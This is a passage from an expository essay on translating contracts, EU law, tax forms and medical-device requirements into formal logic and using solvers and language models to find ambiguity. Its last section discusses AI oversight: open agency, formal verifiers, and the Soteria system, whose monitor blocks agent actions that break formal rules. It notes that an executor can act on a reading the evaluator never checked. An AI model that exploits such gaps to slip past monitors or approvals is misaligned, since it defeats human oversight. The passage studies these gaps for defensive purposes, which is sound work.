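payment_due > 70
```

Every complaint from day 29 onward satisfies them. The deadlines are compatible only if Chris complains on the day of closing, because 28 + 28 + 14 = 70.

However, the conflict depends on a reading that the encoders chose. The contract's full text, which Khoja and colleagues print in an appendix, provides that claims "expire after 42 business days" but does not specify when the 42 days begin. The encoders counted from closing. If the period starts with Chris's complaint, it lasts exactly as long as Eva's 28 and 14 days combined, and the conflict disappears. The clause about fixing the problem is also unclear, and its 28 days may run from the transfer of the shares. These are the results for a complaint on day 42, treating business days as ordinary days, as the tool does:

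| Eva's 28 days start at | The 42 days until expiry start at | Last day for Eva to pay | Claim expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| complaint | closing | day 84 | day 70 |
| complaint | complaint | day 84 | day 84 |
| closing | closing | day 70 | day 70 |

The solver correctly reported a conflict between the formulas, but the problem in the text is at least partly an ambiguity, which the encoders had resolved before the solver ran. A lawyer who saw only the tool's output might lengthen the expiry period instead of adding the starting date the clause needs.

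### Checking formulas is not checking the contract

The bakery's formulas differ from its contract in other ways too. If the bakery can make only 8,000 pretzels a day, the compensation depends on where one looks:

| Version | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Contract text: €100 for every 100 missing pretzels | €2,000 |
| Text block: €1,000 for every 100 missing pretzels | €20,000 |
| Formula printed in the paper: (10,000 − pretzels/100) × 1,000 | €9,920,000 |

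The last amount comes from a misplaced bracket and is 248 times the price of the bakery. The formula for the guarantee also requires exactly 10,000 pretzels, not at least 10,000, so a bakery that makes 12,000 would breach it. The contract text also contains an error. A clause on the buyer's remedies refers to the guarantees in section 1, but they are in section 2. The text block points to the right guarantee, so the encoding silently corrects this error and the solver cannot detect it.

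The slips in Khoja and colleagues' example suggest that formulas can fail to match a contract's text even after legal experts review them. The team considers such a mismatch unlikely because its own legal experts reviewed the formalizations. The slips are in an invented contract and don't undermine the method itself. A few test cases, such as a bakery that makes 12,000 pretzels, would have exposed most of them.

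The team also tried the tool on a realistic contract of 21 pages and about 11,300 words, based on a template from a German form book. They planted five inconsistencies, and the tool found all five, taking at most 30 milliseconds per check. One planted clause set a minimum of €20,000 for any compensation claim, while another capped total compensation at 1 percent of the €1.8 million price, or €18,000, so the seller would never have to pay any compensation. In another pair of clauses, interest on the price started only after the latest date the buyer could pay it.

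These conflicts are easy to miss when the clauses are pages apart, and the tool finds them quickly once someone has translated the contract by hand. Because the team planted the faults, the test does not show how often real contracts contain them. It also did not measure whether the tool helps anyone notice a clause with two readings.

### What Stipula and L4 make a drafter state

Some languages for contracts have a fixed place for information that drafters often leave out. Silvia Crafa, who found the problem with the order of steps in Italy's electoral law, designed one of them, Stipula, with several colleagues. In Stipula, the drafter attaches each action to a party and a state. The small loan's rules on notice and late payment look roughly like this:

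```
@Late Bank : give_notice() {
    now + 10 days >> @Late => @InDefault
} => @Late

@Late Borrower : pay(amount)
    (amount == 550) => @Repaid
```

Only the bank can give notice, and only while the loan is late. The loan remains late after the notice and goes into default ten days later if it is still late then. To write this rule, the drafter has to decide who can act, when, and what state follows.

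In Stipula, a party can take an action only in the states for which the drafter has written it, so under these two rules a borrower in default can't pay through the program at all. With the same omission in Flood and Goodenough's table, she could pay, but the payment would have no effect. The prose doesn't address the case, so neither result follows from it.

L4, a language that researchers and developers in Singapore created for laws and contracts, has keywords for the parts of an obligation. In simplified form, clause 4 of the small loan becomes:

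```
PARTY   Borrower
MUST    pay 550
WITHIN  10 days of notice
HENCE   the loan is repaid
LEST    the loan is in default
```

`HENCE` introduces what happens if the borrower pays, and `LEST` introduces what happens if she does not. A drafter who fills in these lines has to state a deadline and a consequence. The `WITHIN` line would also have raised the question of when the bakery's 42 days begin.

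L4 programs also define the kinds of things that the rules cover and can include statements for the computer to prove. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022) gives the example that a car on a particular road on a particular day has only one speed limit. If two rules set different limits for the same car, the proof should fail and reveal the conflict. According to the L4 documentation's *How L4 Approaches Law*, software can also detect underspecified rules. For instance, a motor policy might set one deductible for drivers under 25 and another for drivers over 25. Checking that every age has a result would reveal that no rule covers a driver who is exactly 25. The check would miss this gap if the encoder had typed "25 or over" out of habit.

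Insurance is an obvious use for these languages because insurers have to sort many claims by fixed conditions. *Stanford CodeX's Insurance Initiative Project*, a page from Singapore Management University's computational law center (CCLAW), describes a proof of concept that encoded an AXA motor insurance contract in L4. The broader aim was to help people evaluate claims and compare coverage. Legalese, a company that develops L4, reports pilots with insurers, government agencies and drafting offices. Encoding a complete policy shows that L4 can express at least one reading of it, but does not show whether the policy has another.

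### The parties can ask each other

An encoder who finds a doubtful clause in a draft contract can ask the parties what it means before they sign, which is rarely possible with a statute. Chris could ask Eva when the 42 days begin, and they could add five words to the contract. If they disagreed, they could bargain over the answer or adjust the price.

If Chris raises the same question after signing, while he is waiting for compensation, he may alert Eva to a reason not to pay. The loan agreement allows amendments only in writing and with both signatures, so either side could block a clarification that would cost it money.

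Some parties prefer not to clarify an ambiguous clause, even before they sign. Raising one point may reopen others that took weeks to settle, and each side may privately expect a court to favor its own reading. As in legislation, an open term can also be a deliberate compromise. *Contract as Automaton* notes that the lawyer who drafted an ambiguous term, or a trader who understands it better than the other side, may regard it as an advantage. Courts customarily interpret contracts against the party that drafted them, which reduces this advantage. The parties can't leave everything open. In Delaware, for example, a contract is valid only if its terms are sufficiently definite.

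A tool that finds ambiguities may be most useful when both sides run it on the same draft before either knows who will benefit from them. A company that runs it alone learns where the ambiguities are and can choose not to tell the other side.

### Which version prevails

When a contract exists in both prose and code, the two versions can disagree, and the parties need to know which one binds them. Bilingual contracts often contain a clause that gives one language priority, and the parties to a coded contract can include a similar clause that gives priority to either the prose or the code.

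If the prose prevails over the code, a judge can read the binding text and treat the code as a faulty attempt to carry it out. Suppose a program applies the bakery's text block and transfers €20,000 from Eva's account when the contract promised Chris only €2,000. Eva is entitled to the €18,000 difference, but she may have to sue to recover it.

If the code prevails over the prose, its mistakes become terms of the contract. Eva could then be in breach because her bakery makes too many pretzels, even though she guaranteed "at least" 10,000. Giving priority to the code removes some doubt about how to calculate a payment, but it is hard on a party who could read only the prose.

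The parties could also agree that the code controls arithmetic and the order of steps, while the prose controls what each event means. Flood and Goodenough divide their agreement this way, leaving the definitions of events mostly to ordinary language. Some disputes would still not clearly belong to either category. If the contract promises compensation per 100 missing pretzels, the parties could disagree about whether a shortfall of 150 counts as one unit, one and a half or two, and about whether that is a question of arithmetic or of meaning.

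Flood and Goodenough wrote that "neither form has full precedence" in their work, because they revised the prose and the automaton together. This is a sensible way to draft, since the drafters make a correction whenever the two versions disagree. But if neither version had precedence in a signed contract, a court would have to work out what the parties had intended from both.

Generating one version from the other would prevent accidental mismatches, such as the one between €100 and €1,000. Khoja and colleagues envision a tool that produces the contract text from the same blocks as the formulas, and CCLAW's *Towards CNL-based Verbalization of Computational Contracts* describes L4 as convertible into natural language. But if a drafter enters the wrong amount, both versions will contain it. The generated English also needs to show how conditions are grouped. Otherwise, a formula with clear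 brackets could become another ambiguous sentence about people who are "disabled or live alone and have no car".

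## Language models as translators of EU law and device requirements

Khoja and colleagues had to match every clause of a contract to a formula by hand before a solver could check it. Language models can write such formulas directly from the text, and two studies use this to look for ambiguity. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models formalize the same provisions of EU law. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) had one model formalize each safety requirement for a dialysis machine five times. In both studies, a solver then looked for cases where two formalizations give different results.

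### Nine decision trees for each provision

Vernie and Grabmair chose ten provisions, including four articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and one each from the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act. Each provision leads to a yes-or-no result, such as whether a contract term is unfair. The models received the text of each provision without guidelines, case law or neighboring articles. The researchers prompted the models to use their knowledge of EU law and to build the checklist a lawyer would work through, instead of following the wording sentence by sentence.

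The checklist is a tree. The legal result is at the root, and the conditions for it branch out below. Every condition with branches has an operator, which is AND, OR, NAND or NOR. NAND is true unless all the branches are true, and NOR is true only if none of them are.

Vernie and Grabmair explain the method with an invented rule. A company may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The rule then lists two grounds, an expired retention period and a request for erasure, with neither "and" nor "or" between them. Two trees for this rule might amount to these formulas:

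```
A:  legal_basis AND NOT (expired OR requested)
B:  legal_basis AND NOT (expired AND requested)
```

In a real pair of trees, the same condition would probably have two different names, and a solver would treat them as different conditions. Vernie and Grabmair therefore gave all nine trees for a provision to Claude Opus 4.6 to group the conditions that stand for the same legal concept. They chose this model because its groupings varied least when they repeated the task. Consistent groupings are not necessarily right, and when they inspected the groups, they sometimes found that conditions that belonged together had been split between groups.

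The comparison uses the deepest concepts that both trees share as its inputs and ignores everything below them. In the example, only tree B lists the channels through which a person can request erasure, so the comparison drops them and treats the request as a yes-or-no fact. It keeps all five conditions of tree A and five of the seven in tree B. Vernie and Grabmair call the share of conditions kept the coverage and take its geometric mean over the two trees, here √(1 × 5/7), or about 0.85.

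### Finding the smallest disagreements

"A and B disagree" is itself a formula. It uses the exclusive "or", written XOR:

```
A XOR B  =  legal_basis AND (expired XOR requested)
```

So the trees disagree whenever the company has a legal basis and exactly one ground for deletion applies. This gives two minimal cases, one with an expired period and no request, and one with a request before the period has expired. A case is minimal (a "prime implicant" in logic) if it guarantees a disagreement but would not if any one of its facts were left open. The legal basis can't be left open, for example, because without it both trees forbid the company to keep the data.

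The solver collects minimal cases in a loop:

1. It looks for any set of facts on which the two formulas disagree.
2. It removes facts one at a time, as long as the remaining ones still guarantee a disagreement.
3. It records the result, excludes every combination that the result covers, and starts again.

The loop ends when no disagreement is left. With twenty yes-or-no inputs, a minimal case might fix three and leave seventeen open, so it would cover 131,072 combinations.

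A language model then turns selected cases into stories. In the example, a hospital holds a patient's treatment records on a legal basis. The retention period ended last month, and the patient has not asked for erasure. The question is whether the hospital may keep the records. Tree A gives "no" and tree B gives "yes". A lawyer can consider the question without seeing a formula.

Some pairs of trees produced tens of thousands of minimal cases, and one produced 58,283. Vernie and Grabmair grouped the cases that came from the same fork in the trees, kept the shortest case in each group, and kept no more than 25 cases per provision. This left 148 stories. They also dropped pairs whose trees have different operators at the root, because those pairs have no fine-grained case to describe.

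### Similar trees, different results

The nine trees for each provision form 36 pairs, or 360 in total. Vernie and Grabmair set aside pairs with coverage below 0.4, because comparing trees that share almost nothing can reveal few differences. Among pairs with coverage below 0.2, 97 percent were equivalent, meaning the two trees gave the same result in every case the comparison could reach. Of the 304 pairs they kept, about half were equivalent.

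Greater overlap between two trees did not mean fewer disagreements. The rank correlation between coverage and the number of minimal cases was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For example, the two formulas for the pensioners' supplement disagree even though only their brackets differ.

However, the number of minimal cases does not measure how much two trees disagree. With ten yes-or-no inputs, a single minimal case that fixes one input covers 512 of the 1,024 combinations, while twenty minimal cases that each fix all ten inputs cover only twenty. Neither the number of cases nor the number of combinations measures how often the disagreement would affect a real person.

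Gemini 3.1 Pro's trees gave different results from the other models' trees in 71 percent of its pairs, compared with only 32 percent for Qwen 3.5's. Vernie and Grabmair warn against treating this as a ranking of quality. A model that correctly included an exception the other eight had missed would disagree with all of them.

### Police systems that infer race

Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to sort people by traits such as race. The ban does not cover "any labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In one of the 148 stories, an invented company called SecureBio sells police forces a system that infers race from people's faces. The system does not label or filter lawfully acquired datasets, so whether the Act bans it depends on whether the second phrase is a separate exemption.

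The trees by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 give "yes". Those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 give "no". DeepSeek's tree has no matching fork.

Vernie and Grabmair trace the split to the structure of the exception. Four models treated law enforcement as a separate exception, while the other four also required lawfully acquired data. People disagree about the clause too. Vernie and Grabmair report that the European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example of a single exception, and that the civil-society group AlgorithmWatch argues the wording supports a narrower reading.

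The models' two camps do not correspond neatly to the two sides of that dispute. In the pair that Vernie and Grabmair print, Gemini's exception applies if any of its conditions holds, and Claude's applies only if all of them hold. If the conditions are the two that appear in the story, the formulas differ in a second case as well:

| System that infers race | Either condition is enough (Gemini) | Both are necessary (Claude) |
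|---|---|---|
| Police sort faces without labeling lawfully acquired data | exempt | banned |
| A company labels lawfully acquired photos, with no link to the police | exempt | banned |
| Police label lawfully acquired photos | exempt | exempt |

The second row raises the separate question of whether "in the area of law enforcement" applies to labeling too. The closing words of the 1977 health bill caused the same kind of doubt. If law enforcement is only an example of a single exception for labeling and filtering, as the Commission reads it, the system in the first row is banned and the one in the second row is exempt. Neither formula gives that combination. The comparison therefore led to a clause that people actually dispute, but a lawyer asked only about SecureBio might endorse Claude's formula without learning its result for the company with the photos.

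The SecureBio story also mentions a medical use of the system, although this part of Article 5 has no medical exception. A language model wrote the stories, and Vernie and Grabmair did not test whether the stories match the underlying cases.

### An improvised gym contract

In another story, a gym manager improvises a clause that limits the gym's liability for injuries to 500 euros. Maria, the customer, has no chance to change it, and the gym cannot prove that she and the manager negotiated it. Under the EU directive on unfair contract terms, a term can be unfair only if the parties did not negotiate it individually. A term never counts as negotiated if the seller drafted it in advance and the consumer therefore could not influence it. A seller who claims that a standard term was negotiated must prove it.

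GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5 both turned these two sentences into conditions but joined them differently:

| Drafted in advance, no influence | Seller fails to prove negotiation | Negotiated, according to GLM's tree? | Negotiated, according to Kimi's tree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | yes |
| no | no | yes | yes |

Maria's clause is in the third row. Under Kimi's tree, the clause counts as negotiated and so cannot be unfair. Vernie and Grabmair conclude that Kimi made a mistake, because the burden of proof is a safeguard for consumers, not a further condition they have to meet. Claude's tree gives the same result as GLM's for Maria.

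Comparing the trees cannot reveal the error in the last row, because both trees contain it. Suppose the manager admits that Maria had no say in the clause. The gym then makes no claim that it would have to prove, and nobody drafted the clause in advance, so both trees count it as negotiated. But drafting in advance is only one way a term can end up not being negotiated. Vernie and Grabmair noticed that both models had treated it as the definition of a non-negotiated term.

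GLM's tree may also reach the right result for Maria through doubtful reasoning. The directive requires a seller who claims to have negotiated a "standard term" to prove it, but an improvised clause is arguably not a standard term.

### Five formulas for each dialysis requirement

Hall and Eiers built a tool called VERIMED and tested it on 64 published requirements for a dialysis machine. They avoided the problem of matching concepts by giving the model a fixed list of 85 variables, such as flow rates and whether an alarm is on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 formalized each requirement five times, at a setting that makes its output vary. The solver then compared every pair of the five formulas by looking for values that satisfy either of these:

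```
background AND A AND NOT B
background AND B AND NOT A
```

The `background` formula contains obvious facts, such as that a flow rate cannot be negative. VERIMED flags a requirement if the solver finds such values for any pair.

One pair of requirements concerns a sensor that detects air in the blood line. The air limit is 0.2 milliliters for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 milliliters for "200 to 400 mL/min". The model's formulas disagreed at exactly 200. Two ways to write the first requirement are:

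```
A:  IF 0 <= flow <= 200 THEN limit = 0.2
B:  IF 0 <= flow <  200 THEN limit = 0.2
```

No values satisfy A but not B, because A covers every flow rate that B covers. The solver can return values that satisfy B but not A, such as a flow of 200 with a limit of 0.3, so the check has to run both ways. The difference determines whether 0.25 milliliters of air is over the limit when a patient's blood flows at exactly 200.

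If both ranges include 200, the limit there has to be both 0.2 and 0.3, a conflict like the one between the income bands "0 to 200" and "200 to 400". A consistency check of the whole set would miss it, because that check tests only whether the machine has at least one state that satisfies every requirement, and the machine could satisfy both of these by running at 150.

Hall and Eiers demonstrated this weakness of consistency checks by writing a faulty version of each of the 64 requirements. One version reversed what the machine should do when the dialysis fluid is too cold. The set stayed consistent when any one requirement was replaced with its faulty version. Comparing each faulty formula with the original revealed 63 of the 64 faults, but in practice an engineer has no correct original to compare with.

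The choice of formula can also turn a safety goal into an assumed fact. The solver reported that a requirement to stop the blood pump when venous pressure falls below its lower limit was redundant. Under another requirement, the pressure is "always" at least 22.5 mmHg away from that limit, so the emergency never happens in the formal model. An engineer would want the pump to stop when that assumption fails. Hall and Eiers treat such a result as a reason to review the two requirements rather than delete one.

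### What changed when the formulas converged

VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. For each one, the model received the conflicting cases and rewrote the sentence, repeating this until five new formulas agreed, which they eventually did for all 12. The rewritten air-sensor requirements put a flow of exactly 200 in the lower range, which has the stricter limit.

That choice is cautious, but some of the other rewrites changed what the machine has to do:

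| Original requirement | Rewritten requirement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The pump delivers anticoagulant at "the set rate or set volume" | It delivers at exactly the set rate | The option of a set volume disappears |
| The volume pumped backward must not exceed 400 mL | The limit applies only in the initiation phase, with fluid removal on and backward rotation detected | Pumping 500 mL backward in a later phase no longer breaks this requirement |
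| Once the machine confirms an empty dialyzer, the blood pump cannot be started | It cannot be started or kept running | A pump that is already running has to stop |

The third change may be what the engineers wanted, but the second removes a safety limit from most of the treatment. In the original, the limit is a separate sentence after a rule about the initiation phase, so a reader could argue about whether it applies more widely. The rewrite restricts it to that phase.

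A rewritten requirement can converge, meaning the model translates it into the same formula five times, without keeping its author's meaning. The same model wrote both the formulas and the rewrites, so a sentence could converge on the reading that is easiest for the model. VERIMED passes the rewritten requirement to a person for review. That person should also see the conflicting cases, because the new sentence alone doesn't show that the pump once had the option of a set volume.

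Concrete cases also helped the language model correct itself. Hall and Eiers asked it 65 questions about what the machine must do in a given state. Without feedback on wrong answers, 55.4 percent of its final answers were correct. This rose to 80 percent when the feedback named the requirements it had violated, and to 98.5 percent when the feedback also included a counterexample. An answer counted as correct if it followed from the formal model, which could itself misstate a requirement.

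### What a disagreement can mean

Encodings can disagree because the text is ambiguous, as with the flow rate of 200, or because a model makes a mistake, as Kimi did with the burden of proof. They can also disagree because encoders describe the same thing at different levels of detail. VERIMED flagged a requirement to "put the machine in bypass" and rewrote it as "activate bypass mode", which an engineer would read the same way. The disagreement probably arose because more than one entry in the list of variables could represent a bypass.

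With decision trees, a difference in detail is more likely to hide a disagreement. Suppose tree B accepted erasure requests only in writing, and a patient asked by telephone. The two trees could give different results for her, but the comparison would not detect this because it drops the request channels. Matching concepts wrongly can also create a false disagreement or hide a real one.

To use disagreement as a sign of ambiguity, an analyst needs to know roughly how often models simply get the translation wrong. The error rate depends heavily on the text. Tax forms are among the easier texts because they show ordinary taxpayers which numbers to add. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn US tax forms and their instructions into programs, then tested the programs on tax returns prepared by accountants. For the 2025 forms, GPT-6's first attempt calculated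 95 percent of the returns correctly, and Claude Opus 5.5's calculated 52.5 percent. For the 2024 forms, the figures were 100 and 92.2 percent. When GPT-6 could repair its 2025 program using a separate set of worked examples, it reached 100 percent.

Even a perfect score covers only the situations in the test, and the returns exercised about 73 percent of the branches in the tax programs. Han and colleagues therefore also compared 50 individual calculations by Claude Opus 5.5 with a reference program. They proved that 43 were equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven differed. Claude was wrong in six of these, and the reference program was wrong in the seventh, where it gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 when the instructions allow $200,000.

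No comparable figure exists for the ten EU provisions, because Vernie and Grabmair had no answer key. Studies of statutes have mostly measured other things, such as whether the code is valid. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) reports that 88.8 percent of GPT-4.1's Catala code was valid when the model was given 16 worked examples with each task, and 2.2 percent when it was given none. Lorenzo and colleagues also trained smaller models on Catala. The best of these reached 93.3 percent, and its code scored 61 out of 100 for resemblance to code written by people.

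Similarity to human-written code is a poor measure of whether a model's output is correct. One model wrote "on or before April 30" where the reference had "before May 1", and lost points although the two mean the same thing. Another kept an amount in force until the end of 2023 when the human-written code stopped it on October 1, which would give the wrong amount for a claim in November. Lorenzo and colleagues note that some of these dates do not appear in the paragraph the model received, so it invented them. A third output left out an exception introduced by the word "except". Current models would presumably do better, except on dates missing from their input.

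In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), legal experts reviewed, for meaning, ChatGPT-5's translation of Article 6 of the GDPR into PROLEG, a Prolog-based language for legal rules and exceptions. Article 6 allows companies to process data with a person's consent, and a later article lists a factor to consider, "inter alia" (among other things), when deciding whether she gave it freely. The model dropped "inter alia" and made that one factor decisive. Its rule for processing data before a contract also left out the requirement that the customer must have requested it. When the researchers repeated the prompt, the model did not always use the same related articles.

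Wrong formalizations often run without any sign of trouble. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) describes a session with GPT-4 from January 2024. For the rule that a satellite must stay more than 200 kilometers from the International Space Station, the model wrote a program that measures distance along the Earth's surface. The program therefore computes a distance of zero for a satellite 400 kilometers directly above the station. Another program ordered everyone to leave a room, whether or not the rule applied to them. Three of the model's own four tests happened to expect that result, so the program seemed to work. Wiles noticed these errors only when writing the paper. GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer models can also fail without any sign of trouble, as Kimi did with its tree.

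### Mistakes that every formalization shares

A comparison can reveal an error only if at least one formalization avoids it. If all nine models had dropped "inter alia", their trees would have agreed on that point and no story would have mentioned the omission.

The same applies to a reading that a model rarely produces. If it produces the less obvious reading in one attempt out of fifty, five attempts will include both readings only about 10 percent of the time. So the 52 requirements that VERIMED did not flag may still include some that an engineer would find ambiguous. Hall and Eiers also translated their formulas into English and back, and all 64 resulting formulas were equivalent to the originals. That check would not expose a misreading either, because the model would translate it faithfully in both directions.

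Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, but they may have learned from the same commentary on the same laws. A majority vote can even make matters worse. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming, where the task is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is no such position. Of 30 formulas that a model wrote, only five were correct and eight made the same mistake of accepting −1 for every list, so a vote would have chosen the mistake.

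Dai and colleagues try to make a model's attempts less likely to share errors by changing the language it writes in. For each task, they build two small formal languages from pieces of the model's earlier attempts. Both can express every one of those attempts, but the same formula has a different structure in each, so the model cannot simply repeat itself. They accept a formula only if a solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

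This reduced shared errors. Among pairs of wrong formulas, the share that were wrong in the same way fell from 25.2 to 21.9 percent on one set of programming tasks and from 10.1 to 5.7 percent on another. Depending on the model and the tasks, between half and four-fifths of accepted formulas were correct by the more lenient of two criteria.

Comparing the two new languages also revealed an ambiguity that was easy to miss when the model repeatedly wrote ordinary formulas. One task asks whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside another word, but the description does not cover an empty word. Of the 22 valid ordinary formulas, 13 required "true" for an empty word and only two required "false". In one of the new languages, eight of ten formulas required "false", while in the other all ten required "true". Someone who used only one of these languages would have seen strong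 agreement and probably looked no further.

This is a single example from programming, and Dai and colleagues leave the question of when such a disagreement points to ambiguity to future work. For law, an analyst could ask for one version in Catala and another in Prolog, but differences between the languages, such as how they treat missing facts, could also cause disagreements.

### Comparing a reading with what happened

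Records of real decisions can test encoded rules without relying on any encoder's reading of the text. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* uses such records to test rules that determine which Korean companies count as small or medium enterprises, a status that brings tax and procurement benefits. Jinhyung Bae, the study's author, wrote a program from the law and compared its results with the status that listed companies state in their annual reports. The two agreed in 89.1 percent of 10,901 company-years.

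Bae classified a sample of 60 of the remaining disagreements. About a third pointed to ownership rules that the program leaves out, and about a quarter to a grace period that a company had probably used before the data began. Few disagreements in the sample seem to reflect a misreading of the law, so a raw count of mismatches would greatly overstate the ambiguity.

One provision, however, has two readings. When Korea changed its size limits in 2015, companies that had qualified under the old rules kept their status until March 31, 2018. The provision adds that these companies do not count as small or medium enterprises under a separate rule, which normally lets a company keep its status for three more years after it outgrows the limits. This may exclude them from the three extra years only while their temporary status lasts, or permanently. A company that was still too large on April 1, 2018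 keeps its status until 2021 under the first reading and loses it immediately under the second.

The two readings give different results for 189 company-years in the records. The company's report matches the second reading, which Bae had used in the program, in 130 of them and the first reading in the other 59. This is evidence of how companies understood the provision, but it does not prove that they were right. Bae could find no court decision or official interpretation that settles the point.

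Giving a language model the right provisions improved its program's agreement with Bae's own reading more than its agreement with the records. Part of that gap was built into the comparison, but it still shows the risk of grading a program against the test designer's own interpretation. No method of selecting the legal text was best for all four models.

### No measurement against expert labels

Neither Vernie and Grabmair nor Hall and Eiers compared their results with clauses that experts had already labeled as ambiguous or clear, so their studies do not show how many flagged cases are false alarms or how many ambiguous clauses the method misses. Vernie and Grabmair discuss two of their 148 stories in detail, one about a disputed clause and one about a model's mistake. Two stories are too few to estimate how many of the other 146 involve disputed clauses and how many involve model mistakes.

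In a suitable test, several lawyers or engineers would independently read each clause, list every reading they consider reasonable, and describe a case where those readings lead to different results. Researchers could then count how many of those cases the models' formalizations uncover and how many other disagreements they produce. For dialysis machines, the people who wrote the requirements could often say which reading they intended.

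Experts will sometimes disagree about how to label statutes. The reviewers of ChatGPT-5's version of the GDPR objected that it had narrowed "vital interest" to life and physical integrity, since private property might also count. But Recital 46 describes an interest "essential for the life" of a person, so another lawyer could agree with the model. If the researchers gave that phrase a single label, they would count a disagreement between models as a false alarm even though the lawyers disagreed about the same thing.

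## Checking plans written by AI systems

When an AI agent writes a plan for a company, the person who approves it can decide what each sentence should mean, whereas lawyers can disagree for years about a phrase in the GDPR. But first she has to notice which sentences are unclear. One proposal for finding them is to have language models translate the plan into a formal language several times before she approves it. A solver then looks for cases where the translations give different results, and she decides what should happen in each.

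### Deleting inactive accounts

Suppose an agent at a photo storage company proposes this step:

> Email users inactive for six months and delete their accounts unless they reply within 30 days.

Two translations might look like this:

```
A:  delete IF   last_login + 6 months <= sent
          AND   NOT (reply <= sent + 30 days)

B:  delete IF   last_use + 6 months <= sent
          AND   NOT (reply <= delivered + 30 days)
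```

Here `sent` is the day of the mailing and `delivered` is the day the email reaches the user's mailbox. `last_login` and `last_use` are the dates of the last login and the last account activity before the mailing, and `last_use` includes automatic backups from a phone. Version A treats people as inactive if they have not logged in, and starts the 30 days when the company sends the email. Version B treats them as inactive only if there has been no activity on the account, and starts the 30 days when the email arrives.

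The mailing goes out on March 2, 2026. These three users all last logged in on July 10, 2025:

| User | What happens | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Her phone backs up her photos every night. She never replies to emails. | deleted | kept |
| Ben | He has not used the account since July. His mailbox is full, so the email arrives on March 6. He replies on April 3. | deleted | kept |
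| Carla | She has not used the account since July. The email arrives on March 2, and she never replies. | deleted | deleted |

Ana's case depends on what "inactive" means. Ben's depends on when the 30 days start, which puts his deadline on April 1 in version A and April 5 in version B. The person approving the plan can decide both cases without reading a formula. If she wants to keep both accounts, the agent can rewrite the step to mention backups and count the 30 days from delivery.

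A solver searching for facts that make A true and B false would find users like Ana and Ben. It would find no facts that make B true and A false, as long as someone has encoded the rules that a login counts as a use and that no email arrives before the company sends it. Version A therefore deletes every account that version B deletes, and some others.

Writing the formulas also raises questions that the comparison does not. If Ben's email address no longer exists, the message never arrives, so version B has no deadline for him. Six months after August 31 would be February 31, which does not exist, so the program needs a rounding rule.

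### Approving one plan and carrying out another

In 2023 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed the open agency model, which divides up the work that a single powerful AI agent might otherwise do. Some systems propose plans, others evaluate them, people choose one, and separate systems carry it out as a series of limited tasks.

This division of labor works only if the evaluator and the executor read the plan the same way. If the evaluator assumes version B, it will correctly predict that Ana keeps her photos under that version, but she will lose them if the executor follows version A. Both readings of the sentence are reasonable, but nobody has evaluated the one the executor followed.

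The same problem affects safety proposals built on formal specifications. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) notes that translating text into logic could be especially important for such proposals. In a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues, a verifier must prove that an AI system's output meets a formal specification, according to a mathematical model of the world. If the verifier checks version B and the executor works from the English sentence, the proof may not apply to what happens.

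The simplest remedy is to give the executor the same formal plan that the evaluator checked.

### Agents that plan in a formal language

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write its plan in a small programming language from the start. Before the agent acts, a verifier checks the plan against formal versions of the company's rules. A language model then carries out the plan, using a flowchart of the remaining steps, while a monitor blocks any action that would break a rule.

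In one example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The airline allows this only within 24 hours of booking, and the agent must first check that the passenger has not already flown any part of the trip. The agent's plan checks the time since booking but does not check for flights already taken, so the verifier rejects it.

He, Desai and colleagues tested the system with four language models on 207 tasks and recorded no rule violations. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88 percent of the airline tasks and 90.4 percent of the retail tasks without a violation, compared with 56 and 46.5 percent for the best alternatives. On a harder set of tasks involving files and documents, the system raised the success rate only from 11.6 to 18.6 percent.

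The monitor and the scoring used the same formal rules, so the perfect record on violations does not show that those rules match the company's policies. A language model drafted the rules and the researchers checked them clause by clause, which took a few hours for each set of tasks. When the researchers later audited the results, they still had to correct some rules and add others. They did not count how many clauses had more than one reading.

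In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 translate plans from ordinary language into formal models, and a program then checked whether each plan would reach its goal. For the plans GPT-5 could translate properly, the check was right 95.9 percent of the time. When GPT-5 judged the plans itself, it was right 99.6 percent of the time. The test plans were puzzles with precise rules for each action, so they probably contained little ambiguity. Even so, some of the formal models passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan meant.

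*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes another approach, which translates an agent's instructions and a company's policies into access rules that a computer can enforce. One language model drafts the rules and another criticizes them until they are good enough. Because this process produces a single set of rules, it can settle an ambiguity without anyone seeing the alternative interpretation.

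As of December 2026, no published study seems to measure how many ambiguities this kind of translation catches in agents' own plans. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that build formal models from records of agents' plans, but those systems use the models to check whether an agent meets a specification. The closest evidence on ambiguity comes from company policies and technical requirements.

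### Refunds, park tickets and software requirements

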